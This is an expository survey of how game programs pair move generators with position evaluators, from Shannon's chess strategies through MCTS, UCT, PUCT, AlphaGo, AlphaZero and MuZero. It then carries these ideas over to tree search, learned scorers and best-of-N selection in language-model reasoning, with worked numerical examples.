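# Generators and verifiers in game search and in language-model reasoning

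## Proposing and judging as two parts of a search

Many programs that play games or solve problems have a generator, which proposes candidates such as moves in a game, lines of an argument or whole solutions, and an evaluator, which judges them. A search procedure uses these judgments to decide which candidates to pursue and which to drop, and finally picks one. This arrangement is about as old as research on artificial intelligence. One of its best-known successes came in October 2015, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none at the board game Go. Researchers have since built language-model systems in which a model writes out reasoning and a second component scores or checks it.

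### Generate and test

Newell and Simon (1976), in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, defined a problem as a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces possible solutions. Solving the problem means generating something that passes the test. On this account, people have a problem when they know what would count as success but cannot produce it immediately.

Their example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. The test is to substitute a number for X and compare the two sides. A crude generator would try one number after another. A better one makes only changes that preserve the equation's solution, and chooses them by comparing the current expression with the target form, X = E. It subtracts CX and then B from both sides, divides by A − C, and reaches the answer without a wrong try. Part of the test has moved into the generator, which never produces most of the expressions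 that would fail.

Few problems are so orderly. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, described the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Given the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the classic treatise on the subject, it proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each. The main exhaustive method its designers had devised would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal but not which are useful, and Newell and colleagues compared this to chess, where a player knows the legal moves and still has to find a suitable one. The Logic Theorist made the search manageable by trying only selected options. When it tried to derive a theorem by substitution, for instance, it used only about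 a tenth of the theorems in its memory, those most similar in form to its goal.

Newell and Simon listed three preconditions for such selectivity: the solutions must not be randomly distributed among the candidates, the pattern in their distribution must be detectable, and the generator must be able to change its behaviour according to the pattern it detects. If solutions are randomly distributed, no generator can do better than chance. A good test does not make a generator selective. Checkmate is easy to recognise, but no person or program of the time could simply generate winning moves, so chess players had to generate plausible alternatives and judge them by approximate measures that were often wrong.

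### Why a program cannot look at everything

A state is the situation at one moment, which in a board game means the position and whose turn it is. An action is a legal move, which turns one state into another. Drawing a branch from the current state for each action, then a branch for each reply, and so on, produces a tree. Its branching factor, or breadth, is the number of actions available in a typical state, and its depth is the number of actions from the start to the end of the game. A tree with breadth b and depth d contains about bᵈ different sequences of moves.

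*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, put b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, which gives 35⁸⁰ sequences, or roughly 10¹²³. For Go it put b at about 250 and d at about 150, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰. The mathematician Claude Shannon had already made a similar estimate for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Using rounder figures, he arrived at 10¹²⁰ variations and calculated that a machine handling one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. His figure was far too low, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years, but even 10⁹⁰ years is too long for faster hardware to make the search practical.

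If a program could search the whole tree, it would play perfectly. It would start from the finished games, whose results the rules settle, and work backwards. Each earlier position is worth whatever the player to move can secure from it, on the assumption that the opponent also plays perfectly. In symbols, with V(s) for the value of state s to the player whose turn it is, and f(s, a) for the state that action a leads to:

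V(s) = the result of the game, if s is a finished position;
V(s) = the largest value of −V(f(s, a)) over all legal actions a, otherwise.

The minus sign is there because one player's gain is the other's loss. Practical game programs approximate this calculation and differ in which parts of the tree they leave out.

Shannon described two ways to shorten the search. A type A strategy examines every move, but only to a fixed depth. It then uses a formula to estimate how good each position at that depth is, and works backwards as above. In his illustration White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with estimates of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Even this shortened search is slow. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which takes more than sixteen minutes per move at a microsecond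 each. The search may also stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces, where the estimate means little.

A type B strategy examines only selected moves and follows the forcing ones until the position has calmed down. To select moves, Shannon proposed a second formula that rates how much a given move in a given position deserves exploring. Checks, captures and attacking moves would get high ratings and defensive moves middling ones, and the threshold would rise with depth so that the search followed fewer side lines. He warned that the screening must not remove moves that merely look bad, such as one that leaves a piece open to capture, because such moves are often very strong. The warning applies to every later generator too, because an evaluator cannot recover a move that the generator left out.

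Shannon's two formulas serve as generator and evaluator, and they shrink the tree in different directions. In Silver and colleagues' terms, a policy, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a state, cuts the breadth because the search can concentrate on the probable moves. An evaluator cuts the depth because the search can stop at a position and use an estimate in place of everything below it. A program for Go needs both cuts. Suppose, for illustration, that the generator keeps five moves out of 250 and the evaluator allows the search to stop after ten moves. Cutting only the depth leaves 250¹⁰ sequences, about 10²⁴, and cutting only the breadth leaves 5¹⁵⁰, about 10¹⁰⁵. Making both cuts leaves 5¹⁰, a little under ten million, which a computer can manage.

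The best division of work between proposing and judging has depended on the game. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, most early chess programmers preferred type B, but type A programs overtook it in the 1970s as computers became faster, and most chess programs today are still closer to type A, with some selectivity added. Newell and Simon had wrongly thought brute force unpromising for chess. Go favored a more selective search. The methods that reached superhuman strength in chess did not work in Go, partly because nobody had a good formula for judging a position. AlphaGo used trained neural networks both to propose moves and to judge positions, and in its match with Fan Hui it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov.

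### Three kinds of judge

Evaluators differ greatly in reliability. The most reliable is an exact checker, which applies fixed rules and is never wrong about what it checks. The standard example is scoring a finished game of Go, where counting determines who won.

Exact checkers usually work only on finished games, but Shannon gave the game of Nim as an exception. Two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can judge any position by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another. The player about to move is in a losing position if every column contains an even number of ones, and in a winning position otherwise. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101. The middle column holds a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the first pile, which makes every column even. A program with this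 rule never needs to look more than one move ahead. Shannon thought that chess would probably never have such a rule. Deep search is useful when the judge is exact at the end of the game but uncertain before it.

A value estimate judges who is likely to win from a position in the middle of a game, and it can be wrong. Shannon's formula for chess counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. Shannon acknowledged that such principles hold only statistically. If White's queen has just captured Black's, the formula puts White a queen ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. AlphaGo replaced the hand-made formula with a network trained on the results of games that the program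 had played against itself. That network approximates a value function, which gives the expected final result from a state, assuming a specified way of continuing the game.

The remaining kind is a model trained to score the quality of written reasoning. Papers often call it a verifier, which suggests more certainty than it has. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the score in the most common form is the probability that a text resembles those marked as preferred in a set of comparisons. Other forms are meant to judge correctness more directly. An outcome reward model judges a finished solution, while a process reward model judges individual steps, even if the solution is unfinished.

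*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) quotes a school problem that shows how a learned scorer differs from an exact checker. Herman feeds the birds half a cup of seed every morning and half a cup every afternoon in December, January and February. How many cups does he need? The written solution adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, adds the two halves to get one cup a day, and concludes that he needs 90 cups. If the right answer is on file, an exact checker can be a few lines of code that compare it with the last number in the solution. Developers use such checks in training to reward a model for answers that match. When someone asks a new question, there is no answer on file, but a learned scorer can still read the solution and return a score such as 0.9. It should return a much lower score if the second step gives two cups a day, but it isn't guaranteed to.

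It also matters what an exact checker tests. Jurafsky and Martin describe training tasks in which the model must write an essay on aluminium cans that has more than 30 sentences and includes three given words. A program can check the length and the words without error, but an essay that passes may still be wrong about aluminium.

### What a language model generates

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it picks a special token that marks the end. Picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities is called sampling.

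A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the picking is. The model first gives each token i a raw score uᵢ. The program divides the scores by the temperature τ and converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the words "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary reduced to four tokens. The rounded probabilities are as follows.

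| Next token | Raw score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At a temperature near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and at high temperatures it picks almost evenly among tokens. If it always picked the most likely token, it would produce the same text every time, and an evaluator would have nothing to choose between. Producing different candidates for a search therefore requires some randomness, but too much brings in odd tokens that spoil the text.

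In the vocabulary of games, the text so far is the state, the next token is an action, and the model's probabilities are a policy. The breadth can exceed 100,000 tokens, and a single token such as "the" gives an evaluator little to judge, so designers usually work with larger units. A chain of thought is a passage in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers first obtained such passages by putting worked examples in the prompt, and developers now train models to write them by default. A reasoning step is a chunk of the passage, perhaps a sentence or a line, like the one in the birdseed solution that adds up the days. The system's designer decides where one step ends and the next begins.

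Lambert uses the term inference-time scaling for improving a model's results with more computation during generation, either through a longer chain of reasoning or through several separate responses. Game programs do something similar when they search longer before choosing a move.

Language-model reasoning resembles game search, but games have advantages. Shannon chose chess partly because its allowed moves and its goal are sharply defined. In the games Silver and colleagues considered, the state is also fully visible, each action has one definite result, and the rules give every finished game an exact score, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from the outcomes. Written reasoning has no list of legal next steps. A false line can go unnoticed in the middle of a solution, and many questions have no equivalent of a final score. Whether separating proposing from judging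 should also work for language models therefore depends on which of these properties made it work in games, and on how many of them reasoning shares.

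## How game programs combine a move generator with a position evaluator

Designers of chess programs started with a usable position evaluator and added a small amount of move selection. Go programs became strong only after designers found a way to judge positions without a formula, and then a good way to propose moves.

### Minimax with a hand-written evaluator

The traditional chess design is Shannon's type A search with many refinements. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it using Stockfish, an open-source program that won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2016. Stockfish's formula multiplied hand-chosen features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, by tuned weights and added the results. Before applying the formula, the program played out any pending captures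 and checks to avoid miscounting a queen that the opponent was about to recapture. The search then worked backwards from the estimates using minimax, the procedure Shannon described.

Alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work without changing the answer. In Shannon's example, White's first move guarantees an estimate of at least +1. If the program then finds a Black reply to the second move that leaves White at −7, it can reject that move without examining Black's other replies, because they cannot raise the move's value above −7.

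Pruning saves more time when the program examines good moves early, because they let it discard others quickly. Stockfish orders moves using a shallower search and rules of thumb, such as rules about captures. This ordering is a weak generator. A poor ordering makes the search slower but doesn't by itself change the result. However, Stockfish also has riskier rules that search unpromising moves less deeply, which can change the result.

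### Monte Carlo tree search

Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues recount how computer Go changed when programmers turned to Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. To judge a position, the program plays it out to the end with quick, partly random moves for both sides and counts the score. One such rollout reveals little, but the average result of many estimates how good the position is. The method needs no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

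Plain averaging is seriously flawed because it gives weak replies as much weight as strong ones. If a move allows the opponent two replies, one leaving the program with a 90% chance of winning and the other with 10%, rollouts that choose between them evenly will value the move at 50%. Against a competent opponent, it is worth 10%. If the program identifies the stronger reply and sends 95 of every 100 rollouts through it, the average falls to 14%, close to the minimax value of 10%.

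Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) steers its simulations in this way at every position it has stored. Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published versions of it in 2006. The program keeps a tree of positions, which at first contains only the current one, the root. For each move in the tree it records how often the search has tried the move and the average result. It then repeats four phases, usually thousands of times:

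1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it comes to the edge of the tree. The score combines a move's average result with a bonus for moves that the search has tried less often.
2. Expansion: the program adds the new position to the tree, with its legal moves.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the value of the new position, by a rollout in the original method.
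4. Backup: it goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count and works the new value into each average, reversing its sign (or subtracting it from one) for the opponent's moves.

When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move at the root with the most visits. Silver and colleagues explain that this is less sensitive to outliers than choosing the move with the highest average. A move that the search has tried only twice can have a high average by luck.

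The bonus in the selection phase comes from the study of bandit problems. In these problems a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out better. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed treating every position in the tree as a bandit problem of its own, with moves as the machines. They named the method UCT, for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. If the search has visited a position N times and tried move a from it n(a) times, with average result Q(a), UCT picks the move with the largest value of

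Q(a) + C · √(ln N / n(a))

where C is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries others, so the program never abandons a move for good. It does, however, spend most of its visits on the moves that look best, and the averages higher up the tree drift towards the minimax values.

A bandit formula may not be the right way to choose a move. It limits a gambler's losses during learning, but a program loses nothing by trying bad moves in simulation and only needs its final choice to be good. Domshlak and Feldman argued in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that other forms of Monte Carlo search are likely to suit this kind of decision better.

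### What the convergence result promises

Kocsis and Szepesvári stated a theorem that, in decision problems of limited length, the probability that UCT picks a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations n increases, and the average error in its estimate of the root's value shrinks at least as fast as log(n)/n. They also tested UCT on random game trees in which the sum of the values of the moves played decides the winner. On trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20, and on trees with eight moves per position and a depth of 8, UCT settled on the right move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta. The number needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of final positions in the tree. Plain Monte Carlo sampling levelled off at a substantial error rate. In these tests they used a modified bonus that faded with depth, so the results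 do not directly test the rule in the theorem.

In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), Shah, Xie and Xu pointed out that one step of the proof requires a form of independence that does not hold in a tree. A position's results depend on which moves the search picks further down, and those choices depend on earlier results. Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a different bonus, proportional to N^(1/4)/√n(a), which grows faster than the logarithmic one when the search neglects a move. Later theoretical work, including *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), also uses polynomial bonuses of this type.

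UCT still converges despite the gap. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, observed that the growing bonus makes the search keep revisiting every position, so it eventually finds the best line. They were concerned with how long this could take, and constructed a tree in which one line of play leads to the full reward of 1, but leaving it at any step gives a guaranteed, smaller reward. In a tree ten moves deep, leaving at the first move gives 0.9, leaving at the second gives 0.8, and so on. Until the search reaches the end of the best line, each step along it therefore looks worse than leaving.

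In this tree, if a position on the best line needs m visits before the search finds the full reward, the position above it needs at least exp(m/2D²) visits, where D is the depth. With D = 10, a position that needs 2,000 visits requires about 22,000 at the position above it, which in turn requires about 10⁴⁸ at the next one up. Coquelin and Munos concluded that the waiting time can grow as a series of nested exponentials, nearly one for each level of the tree. This is an extreme case of Shannon's warning about moves that merely look bad. UCT never excludes such a move, but in a bad enough tree it may not return to it in a realistic time.

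Convergence is also a weaker guarantee when the search stops at an estimate instead of the end of the game. Shah and colleagues analysed a fixed-depth search that uses an evaluator with an error of up to ε at the bottom of the tree. They bounded the final error by δε plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n, where δ is a constant below one and n is the number of simulations. Extra simulations reduce only the second term. In their setting, δ is below one because later rewards count for less than earlier ones, but board games have no such discount. For a game program, the theorem therefore does not guarantee that simulation alone will correct a faulty evaluator.

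### Adding a prior to the search

UCT has no generator in the sense of a part that knows which moves are promising. It begins with every move on an equal footing and learns about each by trying it, which is wasteful when there are 250. Rosin, in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, studied bandit problems in which a predictor gives each option a weight in advance. The predictor may be wrong, so the rule has to combine its weights with further trials. AlphaGo and its successors use a variant of Rosin's method, PUCT, in which the weight is the prior probability P(a) that the policy gives to a move:

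Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The policy affects only the bonus, which shrinks as n(a) grows, so the average increasingly determines the move's score.

As an illustration, take c = 1 and a position with three moves. The search has made 16 visits, so √N = 4.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
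| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 4/11 ≈ 0.22 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.60 |

B has the highest score, so the search goes down that branch. Suppose it reaches a new position and the evaluator returns only 0.2. B now has six visits, and its average becomes (5 × 0.55 + 0.2)/6, or about 0.49. With N = 17, the scores are about 0.72 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.61 for C, so the next visit goes to A. If later evaluations left all the averages unchanged, A would get nine more visits and B three more before C got its second.

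Without the priors, UCT with the common bonus of √(2 ln N / n) would have searched C first. C, which had one visit, would have scored 2.75, compared with 1.60 for B and 1.24 for A.

A prior can also do harm if it gives the best move too little weight. In a bandit problem, regret is the total payoff lost by not always playing the best option. Over n trials with K options, the standard rule without a predictor has a guaranteed limit on regret that grows as √(K n log n). For a rule with a predictor, Rosin proved a limit that grows as (1/M)√(n log n), where M is the weight that the predictor gives to the best option. Leaving constants aside, the second limit is lower only if M is greater than 1/√K. With 250 moves, the policy would have to give the best one at least about 6%. These are worst-case limits for a single decision, not a whole tree, but they show that the generator does not have to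 rank the best move first, as long as it gives that move a reasonable share of the probability.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo's designers first trained its generator, a 13-layer neural network, to predict human experts' moves in about 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. They also trained a much simpler rollout policy based on small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24% of the expert moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the network. A rollout of 200 moves would take 0.6 seconds with the network and 0.4 milliseconds with the simple policy.

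Next, the designers copied the policy network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made moves more likely when they had led to wins. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without doing any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

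Finally, the designers trained the value network to predict who would win from a given position if the improved policy played both sides. They first used complete human games, but successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its squared error was 0.37 on new games and 0.19 on the games it had trained on. They then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, which brought the error to 0.234 on new games and 0.226 on the training games. One evaluation by the finished network was nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts played by the improved policy, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

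During a game, AlphaGo used PUCT with c = 5. It judged each position at the edge of the tree in two ways and averaged the results:

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout with the fast policy, and λ = 0.5. The priors came from the network trained on human moves, even though the improved version was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the human-trained network worked better inside the search. They suggested that people choose a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The improved policy was still useful for training the evaluator, and a value network based on its games did better than one based on the human-trained policy.

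To find out what each part contributed, the designers ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. They measured strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Versions without the policy network took their priors from a simpler policy based on patterns.

| Source of priors | Evaluator | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
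| Policy network | Rollouts only | 2,416 |
| Policy network | Value network only | 2,177 |
| Pattern-based policy | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Pattern-based policy | Value network only | 1,655 |
| Pattern-based policy | Rollouts only | 1,457 |
| Policy network | None, and no search | 1,517 |

Removing the policy network lowered the full program's rating by 813 points, more than removing the rollouts (713) or the value network (474). Playing the policy network's top-ranked moves without any search was slightly stronger than searching with rollouts but neither network. Search still helped a great deal when the generator was good, as adding the full search to the policy network raised its rating by 1,373 points. Crazy Stone, the best rival program in the tournament, had a rating of 1,929.

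The two evaluators worked better together than either did alone, and the version that mixed them won at least 95% of its games against the others. Silver and colleagues think the evaluators have different weaknesses. The value network approximates the outcome of games between strong players, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game between weak ones. All versions had five seconds per move, so the ratings reflect the speed of each part as well as its accuracy. The full program's rating also rose with more search, from 2,203 with one search thread to 2,890 with forty.

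### One network and no rollouts

A later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues from the same team described its simpler replacement, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, training its network to match the results of its own searches. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

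AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs. Given a position s, it returns

(p, v) = f(s)

where p is a list of move probabilities and v is an estimate of the result. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network once, stores p as the priors and passes v back up the tree. There are no rollouts, so between the current position and the end of the game the search relies entirely on the network's judgment.

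The generator and the evaluator here share all but the last few layers of one network. To test this choice, the designers trained several networks on the same set of games. Merging the two networks into one made the predictions of expert moves slightly less accurate, but it improved the value estimates and added about 600 Elo points to the program's strength. Part of the gain came from speed, since the program runs one network instead of two. The designers attribute more of it to the shared layers, which had to learn a description of the position that served both purposes. A single model can therefore both propose moves and judge positions in the search.

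Silver and colleagues also measured how much the search contributes. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its highest-probability move, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. By the Elo formula, this gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. No one can measure that rate directly, and the formula is doubtful over such a large gap, but search clearly makes the network far stronger. Even without search, the network's rating was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui with a full search running on 176 graphics processors.

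AlphaZero applied nearly the same program to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separately trained network for each. It predicts an expected result rather than a probability of winning, because chess games are often drawn. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues compared this selective search to the kind Shannon had proposed. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

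MuZero searches without using the rules of the game to work out the result of each move. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues replaced the rules with a network that turns the current position into a list of numbers and, for each imagined move, predicts the next list, the immediate reward, the move probabilities and the value. Training requires these predictions to be accurate, but the lists don't have to describe the board. In Go, MuZero did as well as a search with the real rules, even with ten seconds per move after training on searches of a tenth of a second. On 57 Atari video games, extra search helped much less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. The designers suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero still received the list of legal moves at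 the root of each search, and it learned from real games with real results.

### Properties of games that the search depends on

The rules of a board game let a program list every legal move. AlphaGo Zero's network outputs 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs, and the program discards those for illegal moves. Because the list is complete, a low prior probability delays the search of a good move but doesn't exclude it. Under PUCT with c = 1, an untried move that needs an exploration bonus of 0.5 to be selected gets its first visit after about 2,500 visits to the position if its prior is 1%, and after about 250,000 if its prior is 0.1%.

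The program also has the rules of the game, so it can compute exactly which position each move leads to. Even twenty moves ahead, it reaches positions that could occur in a real game, so any mistake in the search must come from the evaluator or from the choice of which lines to follow. With a learned model such as MuZero's, the predicted positions can also be wrong, as the Atari results suggest.

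The running averages are useful only because later simulations return to the same positions as earlier ones and build on their results. Kocsis and Szepesvári noted that when few positions come up more than once, their method does no better than plain Monte Carlo sampling. In board games, the same sequence of moves always leads to the same position, and the same moves in a different order often do too. Stockfish and the largest version of AlphaGo Zero both keep a table of positions so that they can reuse earlier work when a position comes up again. AlphaGo also keeps the part of the tree below the move it plays and continues from there on its next turn.

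A finished game has an exact score. AlphaGo used this score in every rollout. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use it whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game, but it matters mainly in training, where the network learns from who won. The scoring rules that people use in Go are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, so AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply to any final position.

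Averaging also cancels some of the evaluator's errors. Suppose that four positions are each truly worth 0.50 and a network rates them at 0.42, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.58. The average is 0.50, but a search that takes the maximum returns 0.58. Silver and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why AlphaZero could use a neural network so effectively, when earlier alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those using fast hand-written formulas. They did not test this explanation separately, and averaging alone was not enough, since earlier MCTS chess programs were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. Averaging helps only when the network rates some positions too high and others too low. If it overrates every position in which an attack looks dangerous, the average will be too high as well, and the search will keep returning to those positions because they score well. In some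 problems, searching more can then lead to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology.

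## Reasoning steps treated as moves

To search over written reasoning, a designer must first define a position, a move and a result. The usual definitions let a language model use many of the methods of game search, but the resulting tree has a different shape from a game tree and only one player.

### The text as a position

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, described text generation as a sequence of decisions. Write x for the prompt and a₁, a₂ and so on for the steps that the model writes. Then:

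- the state after t steps is sₜ = (x, a₁, …, aₜ), the prompt plus the text so far;
- an action is the next step, aₜ₊₁;
- the transition appends that step to the text, so sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, aₜ₊₁);
- the reward is zero until the text is complete, and then it is the score of the finished solution, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The language model is the policy. The probability it assigns to a step is the product of the probabilities of the step's tokens, each of which depends on all the text before that token. A step of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

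*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that appending text has one definite result. The program therefore does not have to learn how moves change the position, unlike MuZero. But the text can still be false, as when the model writes that 8 dozen is 80 and that sentence becomes part of the next state. The rules of chess stop a bishop from moving like a knight, but in language-model reasoning any sentence is a legal move. Two solutions that do the same sums in a different order are also different states, so the search cannot pool their results as a game program does when two move orders lead to the same position.

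RAP (Reasoning via Planning), the system in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023), uses a richer state that keeps a description of the situation alongside the actions. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, the state lists where each block is, and the language model predicts the new arrangement after every move. In a word problem, an action is a smaller question, and the model answers it to add a new value to the state. A compact state is easier to judge than a long text, but the model can predict it wrongly.

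### How large a step should be

The definitions don't specify how much text makes up one action. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens in eight sentences, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

| One action is | Depth | Options at each state | Size of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token | 200 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences |
| A sentence | 8 | Too many to list; the program samples, say, 6 | 6⁸, about 1.7 million sequences |
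| A whole solution | 1 | Too many to list; the program samples N | N solutions |

For school word problems, Feng and colleagues limit the search to six sentences per state and a depth of eight. Sampling so few sentences keeps the tree small, but the program can miss a good step that the model would have written on another try. They measured this effect on the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. When they raised the limit from 6 candidates per state to 50, the success rate of one of their searches rose from 43.8% to 80.7%.

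*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a step should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates, and large enough for an evaluator to judge whether it helps. A whole book, for instance, is too large for the model to produce such candidates. The best way to produce candidates also depends on the size of the step. Independent samples of a paragraph usually differ, but those of a short equation often repeat one another, so for short steps Yao and colleagues asked the model to list several different options in a single reply.

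Smaller steps allow finer control but require more computation. In *Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025) note that single-token steps let a search use the model's uncertainty about each token, but that the added computation is large, particularly with MCTS.

The search tree can go deeper than one step even when each action produces a whole solution. Wei and colleagues describe systems in which every state is a complete solution and each action rewrites it. However, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a model to revise its own answers and found that it changed about 38% of correct answers to incorrect ones. They therefore chose among all the versions, by vote or with a learned scorer, instead of keeping the last.

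### Searching without an opponent

The value of a state in perfect play now has a simpler formula than in a board game:

V(s) = the reward, if s is a finished solution;
V(s) = the largest value of V(s, a) over all next steps a, otherwise.

The minus sign disappears because there is no opponent. A winning plan in chess has to work against every defence, whereas a solver needs only one line that reaches the right answer. If nine out of ten continuations fail, the state is still worth 1 to a solver that can find the tenth. Alpha-beta pruning doesn't help here because, with a single player, finding one bad continuation gives no reason to skip the others.

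RAP reflects this difference. When Hao and colleagues applied it to word problems, they valued each step by the highest average reward per step among the continuations found so far. They usually got the best results when they chose the path with the highest reward in any single simulation as the final solution. This gives up the protection against lucky scores that AlphaGo got by playing the most-visited move.

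### Three procedures on one problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that each take two to eight steps. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Four batches make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. The three procedures below use a learned scorer on this problem. The scores are invented for illustration.

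Best-of-N asks least of the scorer. The model writes N complete solutions independently, and the scorer rates each one. With N = 4, the result might be:

| Solution | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 × 12 = 24 per batch; 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 4 + 2 = 6 dozen; 6 × 12 = 72; 72 ÷ 16 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

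Plain best-of-4 returns 5, because the scorer gave its highest score to a solution that gets the size of a dozen wrong. A weighted version, which Snell and colleagues used, adds up the scores of solutions with the same answer and returns 6, with a total of 1.1 against 0.7 for 5. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, does not use the scores and returns the most common answer, also 6. In all these versions, the scorer cannot affect what the model writes.

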